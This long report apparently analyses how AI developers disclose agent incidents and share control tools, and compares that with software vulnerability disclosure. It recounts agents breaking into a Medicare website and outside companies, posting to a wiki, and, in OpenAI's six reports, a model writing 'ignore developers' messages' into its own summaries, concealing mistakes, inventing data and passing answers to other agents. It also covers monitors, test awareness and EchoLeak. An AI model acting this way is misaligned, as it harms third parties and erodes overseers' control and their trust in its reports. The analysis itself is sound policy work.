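OpenAI acknowledged one episode only after outside researchers had made it public. In late August 2026, researchers searching for signs of unauthorised agent activity found DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and then roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents in 2026. The researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

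Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks about the alleged hijacking of a German programming wiki and had kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The company insisted on its good faith, pointing to the incidents it had made public and the outside experts it had brought in, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*.

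OpenAI said it had treated the two events differently, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. It handled Hugging Face as a security incident, for which it had a standard procedure. It regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system's goals or actions depart from what people intended, and as similar to cases it had already described. This explanation is plausible and fits what happened in early July, when JFrog learned of the software flaw at once but OpenAI's own security leaders didn't hear about the message board. But other developers would have benefited from knowing that agents were writing to public websites, whichever department was responsible for the matter.

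### OpenAI's rules for reporting misalignment

OpenAI announced a reporting procedure on 16 September. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and the safety and alignment teams review it and choose one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe them as follows:

| Track | Deadline for a public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
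| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no set number of days |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, and it may delay details for security or legal reasons. It says it leans towards disclosure when it's unsure whether a case matters. It also admits that the criteria need to be more objective, and wants to work on them with other developers, researchers and regulators. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its procedure would inform shared standards and regulations. Standards based on its procedure would also suit OpenAI, because it would have less to change than its competitors.

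Everyone who decides what qualifies works for OpenAI. An employee whose case is turned down can appeal to senior leadership, but if Reuters was right about the wiki, the information had reached senior leadership and gone no further. Cases involving third parties, where outsiders have most at stake, generally go on the track that has no deadline.

OpenAI published six reports on the first day. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore developers' messages into its own summaries of earlier work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data during training. A third searched public code for other people's access keys, failed to find the figures it needed and made up a company's earnings. The remaining reports covered agents that uploaded files to public websites or passed each other answers through the message board. The earliest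 event dated from October 2025 and became public about eleven months later.

These six short reports describe failure modes, the recurring ways agents go wrong, and a competitor could check its own models for each one. The reports also reveal little that is embarrassing. None describes a break-in at another organisation, although OpenAI had by then known about one at an Australian government agency for about a month.

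### Medicare, Gemini and Anthropic

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in mid-August, when the Hugging Face breach prompted it to review earlier tests and training. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. The email explained how the agent had got in and named the page it had used, the details the agency needed to close the security gap. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September.

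Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken nearly three months from the break-in to disclose it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). OpenAI had known for about four weeks when it sent the email, and said it had wanted to give a full account once its investigation was over. It later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government was also slow. Staff read the email on 11 September, told the country's cyber-intelligence agency on the 15th and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). An early warning is of little use if it goes to an inbox that nobody treats as urgent, and arranging a named contact at each agency would have taken both sides almost no effort.

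Google was slower to tell the public. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, reports that Google waited nearly two months and disclosed the hacks only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. The case also shows that laboratories testing a developer's models need its know-how about containing agents.

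As far as public accounts show, Anthropic disclosed its cases before any outsider named them. Soon after the Hugging Face breach, it reported that its models had also hacked real systems during tests, and it later published what Fischer and Presta call a comprehensive report on these incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* noted on 26 August that Meta had made a similar admission.

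The table compares the cases. "Unclear" means that the accounts above do not settle the point.

| Incident | Developer knew | Affected party told | Made public | Revealed by | What other firms could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 20 July | 20 July, after detecting the breach itself | 16 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | Warning signs, where to run monitors, when to stop a test |
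| Wiki posts | Weeks before 4 September | Unclear | 4 September | Outside researchers | A reason to search public sites for agents' messages |
| Medicare website | Mid-August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister | A reason to recheck old test records |
| Gemini break-ins | Nearly two months before publication | Unclear | By November | Google, when a newspaper asked | A reason to check outside testers' containment |
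| Anthropic's test breaches | Unclear | Unclear | By 26 August | Anthropic | A detailed report on its own cases |
| OpenAI's six reports | Unclear | No break-in reported | 16 September | OpenAI | Failure modes to test for |

### Do firms share freely once exposed?

The weeks after 16 July suggest that firms do share their know-how for controlling deployed AI agents. OpenAI identified itself within five days of Hugging Face publishing its notice. It also gave a conference talk, wrote a long report and opened its records to outsiders.

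But OpenAI was open only about the breach that was already public. When it published its reports on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare break-in for at least a week, and it probably knew about the wiki too, but it announced neither. A report on one incident need not cover others, and the Medicare investigation was unfinished. Still, OpenAI had published preliminary findings about Hugging Face after one day.

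What firms lose by disclosing may explain the difference. Much of that loss is to their reputation, and once the victim has announced a breach, most of the reputational damage will happen anyway. Explaining what went wrong then does little further harm, and silence starts to look worse. A firm that admits to a breach nobody has heard of still takes the full damage.

Exposure may affect other firms less. Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures after OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity. Each further admission also makes it harder for customers to punish any one developer by switching to a rival with a clean record. It's impossible to say how often firms stay silent, because undisclosed incidents can't be counted.

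### Events and operating detail

Developers tend to describe events but keep the operating detail private. OpenAI withheld the prompt, limited the excerpts of its agents' reasoning and excluded its safeguards from the independent investigation. Its disclosures are enough for a competitor to learn what to worry about and roughly what to do, but the competitor would still have to build and tune its own monitors. A firm that wanted credit for openness without helping rivals catch up would probably do the same, though some of the missing detail would also have helped attackers.

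OpenAI shared some operating details privately. JFrog received details of the flaws in its software and worked with OpenAI to test the repairs. OpenAI helped Hugging Face with its post-mortem and gave it access to models reserved for trusted security teams. Australia received a late explanation of how the agent had got in. Each recipient could repair a particular weakness and did not compete with OpenAI in training the most advanced models. There is no sign in these accounts that a rival developer received such details.

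Hugging Face published more technical evidence than OpenAI did. As the victim, it had less to be ashamed of, and its business doesn't depend on selling agents that customers trust to stay under control. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, also argued in OpenAI's July post that no company would solve AI safety by working in secret.

How much the missing detail matters depends on what would have stopped the breaches. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts have cautioned that basic cyber controls could have prevented many of these incidents. If so, other developers already had most of the know-how they needed but lacked a reason to apply it to their own tests. Chen blamed both weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress. The case for releasing more detail is stronger for monitoring agents' reasoning, because no textbook exists and a firm has to learn by trial and error which alarms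 deserve attention.

### One disclosure leads to another

Even an account with few details can be valuable if it prompts other firms to check their own records. Matias and Zhang write that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A firm that found an old breach because it read about OpenAI's learned something from the disclosure. But some firms may have already known about their breaches, in which case OpenAI's admission only made it less embarrassing to disclose them.

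At least some of the knowledge predated OpenAI's admission. About a week after the admission, The Decoder reported that METR had recently documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' intentions. METR called on developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, which suggests that many were not yet doing so.

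The best evidence of real discovery comes from OpenAI's review of its past tests and training, prompted by the Hugging Face breach. Only through that review did OpenAI find the Medicare break-in, by then two months old, and a few other cases in which agents had used accounts on outside services. OpenAI already had the records but had not known what to look for. A competitor with similar records could have started the same search on 21 July, without needing OpenAI's prompts or monitoring software.

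## Free tools and paid products for controlling agents

After OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face breach, other developers still had to build and tune their own monitors. They can start from free software, because AI companies give away many tools for testing, watching and restricting agents. Most are open source, so anyone may read the code, change it and build it into a product. The tools usually come without the tuned thresholds, logs and failure records that their makers collected while running agents, although some releases include more than others.

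### Four free releases

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing how AI models behave in invented situations. A researcher briefly describes a scenario, such as an office agent finding evidence of fraud in its employer's files. One AI model, the auditor, then makes up the emails, users and tools the scenario needs and talks to the model under test. Another model, the judge, scores each transcript for deception and other bad behaviour, so researchers can read the worst ones first.

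Petri has an MIT licence, according to The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance*, so anybody can use or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. The first version came with 111 scenarios, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. Anthropic's internal version has about 1,150, according to the system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. The internal version can also give the model real tools on isolated computers and restart real sessions in which earlier Claude models did something reckless. The public scenarios use only simulated users and tools.

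Anthropic says it is holding back because published scenarios could end up in the training data of future models, which might then recognise the test. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic put a lot of effort into this problem for Petri 2.0, adding more realistic scenarios and a filter that rejects implausible ones. As a result, the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested fell by a median of 47.3%.

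So a test can lose value when its owner publishes it, even if no competitor gains anything. That is a reason not to publish the scenarios, but Anthropic could still show them to other developers in private. This loss of value also doesn't explain very well why improvements to the filter stayed internal. Petri 3.0, which came out in May 2026, narrowed the gap with an add-on that runs tests using a model's real instructions and surrounding software.

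OpenAI has released two free models that check text against a written policy (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The user supplies the policy and the text, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. For example, a shop could write a policy against customers who pretend to be staff, then reword it later without retraining the model. Both models are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. They derive from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool that helps safeguard ChatGPT Agent.

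OpenAI kept Safety Reasoner private, but the free version seems to be a little worse or about as good, depending on the test. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% and the larger free model 46.3% on an internal test that counts an answer as right only if it is right under several policies at once. On a public set of examples from 2022, they scored 82.8% and 82.9%.

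The policies and the data probably matter more than this gap. OpenAI released the models without the policies it uses for its own products, although it later published a set for protecting teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform the free models. A company with many labelled failures therefore keeps an advantage over one with only the free models.

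In the announcement, OpenAI did share some operating know-how that a competitor could use to budget for monitoring. To save money, it runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant material to Safety Reasoner. Safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit works much like the checkpoint that AWS sells, with rules written in Cedar or two other formats. It also gives agents verifiable identities and includes an emergency stop. Microsoft released all seven parts under the MIT licence in April 2026 (*Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, 2026).

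Microsoft's announcement mentions more than 9,500 tests, but these check that the toolkit's software works and don't show how agents fail. Microsoft also matches the toolkit's features to all ten risks on a list by OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software security risks, and reports that checking an action takes less than a tenth of a millisecond in nearly all cases. The announcement gives no figure for how many harmful actions the rules stop or how many harmless ones they block. A deployer would need those figures to choose its rules, and Microsoft could get them only from the logs of working agents.

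Uber, a deployer, released the most revealing of the four tools. The tool, ADR, reads the records that coding agents leave on employees' computers and pieces together what the user asked, how the agent reasoned and which tools it called. A quick first check flags suspicious sessions. A slower check then examines those sessions, and can look up a tool's source code, known methods of attack and Uber's policies. By August 2026, ADR was handling more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

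Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, published the code for the main parts of the system and a test built from Uber's records. The test has 302 tasks, made up of 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks. Uber removed sensitive details or replaced them with stand-ins. *ADR* also discloses that the system found hundreds of passwords and other credentials that had accidentally left the company's network. To find weaknesses, a program invents attacks and ranks them by multiplying three scores: how far the attack got, how harmless it looked and how much damage it could do. The paper includes the tuned exponent, 1.2, that Uber applies to the damage score to give it more weight.

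Uber may have been more open because it sells rides, and a competitor that copied ADR would not win many passengers with it. But this is one company, and several of the researchers had university posts, where publishing is part of the job.

The table shows which kinds of know-how each release contains.

| Release | Code | Tests | Rules and settings | Logs and failure records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
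| Petri | Yes | A minority of Anthropic's scenarios | Scoring criteria | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Model weights | One older set, from 2022 | Policies for teenagers | No |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Yes | Only of the toolkit's own software | Means of writing rules | No |
| ADR | Main parts | 302 tasks | Some settings | Only as edited test tasks |

All four companies gave away code or models and kept their raw logs. Tests and settings fall in between. Uber's test suggests that companies could share failure data without releasing the logs by rewriting real sessions as tasks and removing whatever identifies the company. That takes staff time, and a rewritten session may lose the detail that explains the failure.

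Private tests also make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results Anthropic reported for those two models. Some results depended on internal testing frameworks, and others on settings or amounts of computing that customers can't get. Simula found similar practices across the industry, and it found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google on some points.

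### Why companies give tools away

A free tool can raise demand for something else that its maker sells. Suppose a refund agent would be worth $100,000 a year to a shop, but running it takes $80,000 of computing and a $30,000 control tool. The shop won't buy, because the total cost is $110,000. If a company that sells computing gives away an equally good control tool, the shop will buy the $80,000 of computing.

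In the formula for sharing with a competitor, these extra sales are part of r, because the company gets them only if it releases the tool. It gets them even if no other company contributes anything, so free-riding does little to deter it. The gain is largest for a company that supplies most of the market, since the shop could spend its $80,000 with any supplier. A catalogue of agent failures would increase sales less and might even reduce them, which could be one reason companies release code more readily than logs.

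NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, offers free tools that could help it sell chips whichever developer's model a customer prefers. They include Garak, which checks models for weaknesses before release, and OpenShell, which NVIDIA describes as adding security to an agent's environment instead of to the model.

NVIDIA also organised the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members contribute free tools for securing agents. The alliance is also drafting the SAFE plan for exchanging lessons from incidents. It started on 27 July 2026 with nearly 40 companies and had more than 120 member organisations a week later. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) pointed out that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing at the start. Their absence is not very surprising, because all three sell access to closed models and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure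 AI Alliance* warns against leaving defence to "a few opaque systems".

The launch post also asks governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open models. The US government was then considering limits on Chinese ones, and companies that run open models on their own machines need chips. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives were attempts to set industry standards before governments stepped in. Like OpenAI's disclosure procedure, a free tool could shape later rules in its maker's favour.

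Microsoft's motives look similar, except that it has cloud services to sell rather than chips. Its toolkit works with agent software from Google, OpenAI and others, but the announcement ends by recommending Microsoft's own cloud, Azure, as the fastest way to start using it. AI News suggests that Microsoft had little choice about making the toolkit open, because developers in a hurry would probably have bypassed a tool that worked only on Microsoft's platforms. Microsoft hopes to hand the toolkit to an independent foundation, and says that agent governance is too important for any single vendor to control.

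In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people across the industry would see the results as neutral. In the first results Anthropic published from the tool, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the lowest-risk of 14 models, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. The ranking may well have been right, but customers have reason to doubt it when the company that wrote the test comes first. Anthropic had already used models from three companies as judges in Petri 2.0.

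The UK's AI Security Institute has no agents to sell, so it doesn't have this problem. It created Inspect, a free framework for testing models, and Petri runs on it, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. The institute has used Petri to check whether models would sabotage AI research. In this case, know-how has moved both ways between a government body and a developer.

Free tools can also bring in outside work. Anthropic asks users to contribute scenarios, and Microsoft had already received a module for analysing failures when it announced its toolkit. Recruitment is another plausible motive, since engineers who already use a company's tools need less training when they join. Evidence for this is hard to find, because few companies would list it as a reason.

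Anyone can inspect open-source code, whatever its maker hopes to gain, so supporters of open source have a good answer to suspicion about motives. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) argues that open source became widely used because people could see how it worked, not because it cost nothing.

For example, Uber's researchers ran LlamaFirewall, a free tool from Meta for protecting agents, on their own test. ADR caught 67% of the attacks with no false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were real, was two to four times as high as those of LlamaFirewall and two other systems. The researchers built the test from the environment ADR was designed for, which gave ADR an advantage. On AgentDojo, a public test, ADR caught every attack and raised three false alarms in 93 tasks. Any company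 can now repeat the comparison with LlamaFirewall or design a fairer one, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with Safety Reasoner.

Reading a tool's code is less help with what the release leaves out. An engineer who reads Microsoft's code can see how the toolkit would enforce a limit on refunds, but not what the limit should be. The maker's motive also matters after the release, because a company may stop maintaining a free tool once it no longer helps to sell anything.

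### Paid products and the purchase of Promptfoo

Many of the companies that give tools away also sell security products. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, gave the alliance two free tools from its identity platform, Idira. CrowdStrike did the reverse, adapting one of NVIDIA's free models to write search queries for its commercial product Falcon LogScale. It reported 96% accuracy in its own tests. Free code can therefore lower the cost of a paid product as well as compete with it.

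Customers who could download a free tool may still pay for someone to install it, keep it up to date and respond to its alarms. They may also pay for data, because a vendor that monitors agents at many companies can use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the others. That makes the know-how a club good, shared among the vendor's customers but closed to everyone else. The vendor has a reason to keep its records of attacks out of public databases, because they are part of what it sells.

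Firms can also acquire know-how by buying the maker of a free tool, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo. Developers use Promptfoo to test AI applications, including with simulated attacks. Webster and D'Angelo report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it and that teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest US companies relied on it. They founded the company in 2024 and had 23 staff. Investors had valued it at $119m after a 2025 funding round, according to *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (Security Boulevard, 2026).

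OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March without giving a price. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run agents, and to keep developing the free version of Promptfoo. Promptfoo's founders promised that the free version would still work with models from many companies.

OpenAI seems to have kept the promise so far. On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) told customers that it was winding down Evals, its own testing product, and advised them to move to Promptfoo, which it described as open source. This suggests that it does not intend to neglect the free version. But three months was too short a time to tell whether new features and new attack data will reach the free version as quickly as they reach Frontier.

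Some users may also trust Promptfoo less now that OpenAI owns it. TinyFish, an AI company, argued in its newsletter that developers had used Promptfoo on models from more than 60 providers because it belonged to none of them. The default model for grading simulated attacks was already OpenAI's GPT-5, and OpenAI had announced no barrier between the free project and its paid platform. Anyone can copy the code and start an independent version, but bringing over the project's 248 contributors would be harder. Anthropic gave Petri away to address a similar doubt.

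Two older security tools show how differently such projects can turn out. Nessus, which scans computers for known weaknesses, was open source from 1998. In 2005 Tenable, which Nessus's creator Renaud Deraison had co-founded, closed the code of the new version. Deraison complained that competitors were making money from the code and that almost nobody else had helped improve the scanning engine. Earlier versions stayed open, and other developers used them to start a free scanner called OpenVAS.

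Security teams use Metasploit to test whether an attacker could exploit a weakness. The security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009, kept the basic framework free and open source, and sold editions with more automation and better reports.

An open licence protects the code that a company has already released, but not later versions. Nessus also shows that a free tool can close without a new owner, if competitors profit from it and contribute little. OpenAI's plan for Promptfoo resembles Rapid7's for Metasploit, except that OpenAI sells some of the models that Promptfoo tests. OpenAI could therefore lose business if the free tool became better at exposing their faults, but it could also gain, because Promptfoo would expose the faults of competitors' models too.

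### What makers of deployed agents publish

Companies release these tools by choice, so the tools are a poor guide to how open the industry is. The 2025 AI Agent Index, the survey that found nothing public for 135 of 240 safety entries, is a better measure because it covers companies whether or not they had anything to announce. Staufer and colleagues used AI models to find 95 candidate agents, then kept 30 that could act with some independence, were available to the public, handled general tasks and had either many users or a prominent maker. These criteria excluded agents that companies build for their own use, such as an online shop's refund agent.

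The researchers looked for 45 facts about each agent, or 1,350 in all. They relied on public information and companies' replies and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 facts. Excluding the facts about safety, only about 8% were missing.

| Type of agent | Number in the index | Safety entries with no public information |
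|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The business agents had the most blanks, although they are the most likely to work on a company's orders, records and customer accounts. Their makers tend to publish certificates of compliance with general security standards, which show that a company follows certain procedures but reveal little about how its agents fail. Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight safety entries, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information for one.

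Of the 30 agents, seven had open-source frameworks and four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Only OpenAI's Codex had both. Claude Code had a published evaluation, but its code was closed. A company that wants to know how an agent fails may therefore learn more from a detailed report on a closed product than from the code of an open one.

The index describes the situation at the end of 2025, before Microsoft and Uber released their tools and before the breaches of 2026. Some makers may have published more since then. The index also measures only whether information exists, so a vague paragraph counts as much as a full set of results.

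A free tool can spread without the lessons firms learn from using it. For example, HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, uses PurpleLlama, a free set of safety tools from Meta, in its Breeze agents. It also paid an outside firm for a security test, but Staufer and colleagues could find neither the method nor the results. Other PurpleLlama users could have learned how well HubSpot's safeguards held up in that test.

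Companies were more willing to receive information about flaws than to publish it. Eighteen of the 30 agents had a programme for outsiders to report security flaws, sometimes for a reward, but for 25 of them the makers had published no results from their own safety tests.

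## How software companies came to disclose security flaws

Makers of agents accept reports of security flaws through programmes that come from coordinated disclosure, an older practice in the software industry. Whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, then publishes it once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Software companies now routinely publish their own mistakes where competitors can read them, but they took a long time to start.

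### From silence to deadlines

In the 1980s, a person who found a security flaw could do little except report it to the software's vendor and wait. Vendors had little reason to hurry, because fixes cost money and customers didn't complain about flaws they had never heard of. In 1988, after the Morris worm knocked out a sizeable part of the early internet, the US government funded a coordination centre, CERT, which passed reports on to vendors. CERT generally published nothing until a fix was ready, so vendors could still delay.

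Bugtraq, a public mailing list that started in 1993, was partly a reaction to this. Its members practised full disclosure, posting everything they knew about a flaw at once, sometimes with working attack code. They argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already, that administrators could not defend against flaws they didn't know about, and that vendors acted only when embarrassed. Vendors thought full disclosure was reckless. In 2001, after a run of damaging worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy" and complained that the worms' authors had relied on published details.

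Deadlines gave each side part of what it wanted. From 2000, CERT gave vendors 45 days before publishing a flaw, usually whether or not a fix existed. Vendors had time to write a fix but could no longer keep a flaw secret by doing nothing. Once publication is certain, a vendor has less to lose by giving its own account of the flaw, as OpenAI did after Hugging Face announced its breach.

### One flaw from report to publication

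The best-known deadline belongs to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including that of Google's competitors. Suppose one of its researchers finds that a malicious PDF can take over the program an online shop uses to read customers' receipts. Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the case would go roughly like this:

1. On day 0, the researcher privately sends the vendor a description of the flaw and a way to reproduce it.
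2. Within about a week, Project Zero announces that it has reported a flaw, naming the vendor, the product and the date but giving no technical details.
3. The vendor reproduces the flaw, writes a fix (a patch) and tests it. The vendor or another authorised body also gives the flaw a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that began in 1999.
4. On day 47, say, the vendor releases the patch. The shop's IT staff use the CVE number to check that the vendor's notice, their scanner's warning and the news story they read all concern the same flaw.
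5. On day 90, Project Zero publishes the details. It would do so even if the vendor had released no patch.

If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. Publication makes the know-how a public good. Other vendors can use it to check their own products for the same mistake, and security staff can use it to write rules that detect attacks.

Willis (2025) introduced the early announcement in step 2 because many products contain other companies' components. A chip maker may finish a patch for its driver months before phone makers pass it on to customers, and an early warning lets the phone makers ask for the patch. Deployers of agents similarly depend on developers. They might find it useful to know that a developer is investigating a problem with a model, even if they aren't told what the problem is.

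Google gives rivals this help free but probably still benefits, because many people use its services on Apple's phones and Microsoft's computers. The arrangement still caused friction. Project Zero published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed within 90 days, then added a 14-day grace period, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). Project Zero has changed the rule several times since. The table shows when it would publish the details of the PDF flaw under each version if the patch came out on day 47.

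| Rule in force | Day of publication |
|---|---|
| Until 2019: on release of a fix or on day 90, whichever is earlier | About 47 |
| 2020: day 90 in every case | 90 |
| 2021 to November 2026: 30 days after a fix, if it meets the 90-day deadline | 77 |
| From 13 November 2026: day 90 in every case | 90 |
| From 2 February 2027: day 60 in every case | 60 |
| From 3 January 2028: day 30 in every case | 30, before the patch |

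The 2020 rule was supposed to reward vendors for patching early, since their customers would have longer to install the patch before attackers could read the details. Willis (2021) reported that vendors' patching speed hardly changed. The 2021 rule therefore set aside 30 days for installation. Willis also expected to cut the limits to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but they stayed at 90 and 30 until November 2026.

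AI led to the end of the 30-day delay between patching a flaw and publishing its details. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the delay protects hardly anyone. Attackers are also now more likely to find a reported flaw themselves before the vendor has fixed it. Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly cutting the deadline for fixes would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that staff might fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones or give up on a deadline they could not meet. Google therefore lowered the deadline in stages.

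### Paying the finder

Many vendors also pay outsiders for reports. Netscape started the first well-known bug bounty in 1995, and Google and Microsoft had their own by 2013. Bounties are one answer to Arrow's problem with selling information. A researcher who has described a flaw to the vendor has nothing left to sell, but the vendor still has a reason to pay, because it will receive fewer reports in future if it refuses. Many programmes pay only if the researcher keeps quiet until the vendor agrees to publication, so bounties can also help keep flaws secret.

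Bounties also attract people who hope to be paid for very little work. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on a vast number of devices. He ended its bounty in January 2026 because of a flood of poor reports written with AI (Poireault 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*).

### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

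The main evidence that disclosure makes vendors release patches faster is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). The study combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to estimate how likely a vendor was to release a patch at each moment if it had not already done so. Disclosure multiplied that likelihood by nearly two and a half. To use an invented figure, if a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing its patch on any given day, disclosure would raise the chance to about 5%, and half of such patches would be out within 14 days instead of 35. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

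In a simpler comparison, Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched. The curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. One possible reason is that researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first. Arora and colleagues adjusted for severity, so their result is the better guide. But nobody chose at random which flaws to publish, and vendors then released patches far less often than companies do now.

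Project Zero's record fits the main result. Willis (2020) found that vendors met the deadline for 97.7% of the flaws Project Zero reported, whereas some fixes had taken more than six months when the team started in 2014. But there was no comparison group, and vendors may have improved for other reasons, such as automatic updates. They may also have prioritized Project Zero's reports at the expense of other people's, as some vendors warned in 2026.

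Publication also helps attackers. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (2004) that disclosure brought more attacks along with quicker patches. The case for disclosure therefore depends on whether users gain more from early patches than they lose to the extra attacks, which can differ from flaw to flaw. Willis argued in 2021 that defenders need the details too, for instance to check whether a patch works. Language models weaken the argument for secrecy once a patch is out, but they make earlier publication more dangerous because an attacker needs less skill to turn a description into an attack.

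### Agent flaws that fit the system

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through most of the usual steps. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in early 2025. Microsoft gave the flaw the number CVE-2025-32711 and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Both companies made the flaw public in June 2025. Any competitor with an assistant that reads email could then check for the same weakness.

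Disclosure worked for EchoLeak because the flaw was in a specific product, the vendor could fix it, and others could repeat the attack. The same is true of flaws in the software around a model, such as the one OpenAI's agents exploited in JFrog's software store. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws of this kind. An engineer checks each finding, then OpenAI reports it privately and usually publishes it only if the vendor agrees. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline, but it may publish without permission if attackers are using the flaw or the vendor ignores the report. The policy covers only other companies' software, so it doesn't require OpenAI to report misbehavior by its own agents.

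### Failures with nothing to patch

Many agent failures are not flaws in this sense. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish when a model finds and uses access it should not have had. He expected the most useful lessons to come from near misses, which companies seldom publish.

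Intermittent failures are hard to report and harder to declare fixed. Suppose a refund agent accepts a certain kind of fake invoice once in 200 attempts. A researcher who tries 20 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, while a fraudster can keep trying until an invoice is accepted. After the developer retrains the model, a tester would need about 600 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 1 in 200.

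Even with ordinary software, Project Zero often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. Silvanovich writes that this was especially difficult for code that outsiders cannot inspect. Most commercial agents run on such code. Under the new rule, Project Zero still tracks fixes but publishes on schedule whether or not the flaw is fixed. That avoids the argument, but publishing a trick that still works on every agent of a certain type could do a lot of damage.

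The same trick may also work on several developers' models, because developers use similar training methods and data. A researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed, but telling all of them makes a leak more likely. Software has had a few similar cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in several manufacturers' processors that became public in 2018. Project Zero gave the manufacturers more time than its policy allowed, which it has rarely done.

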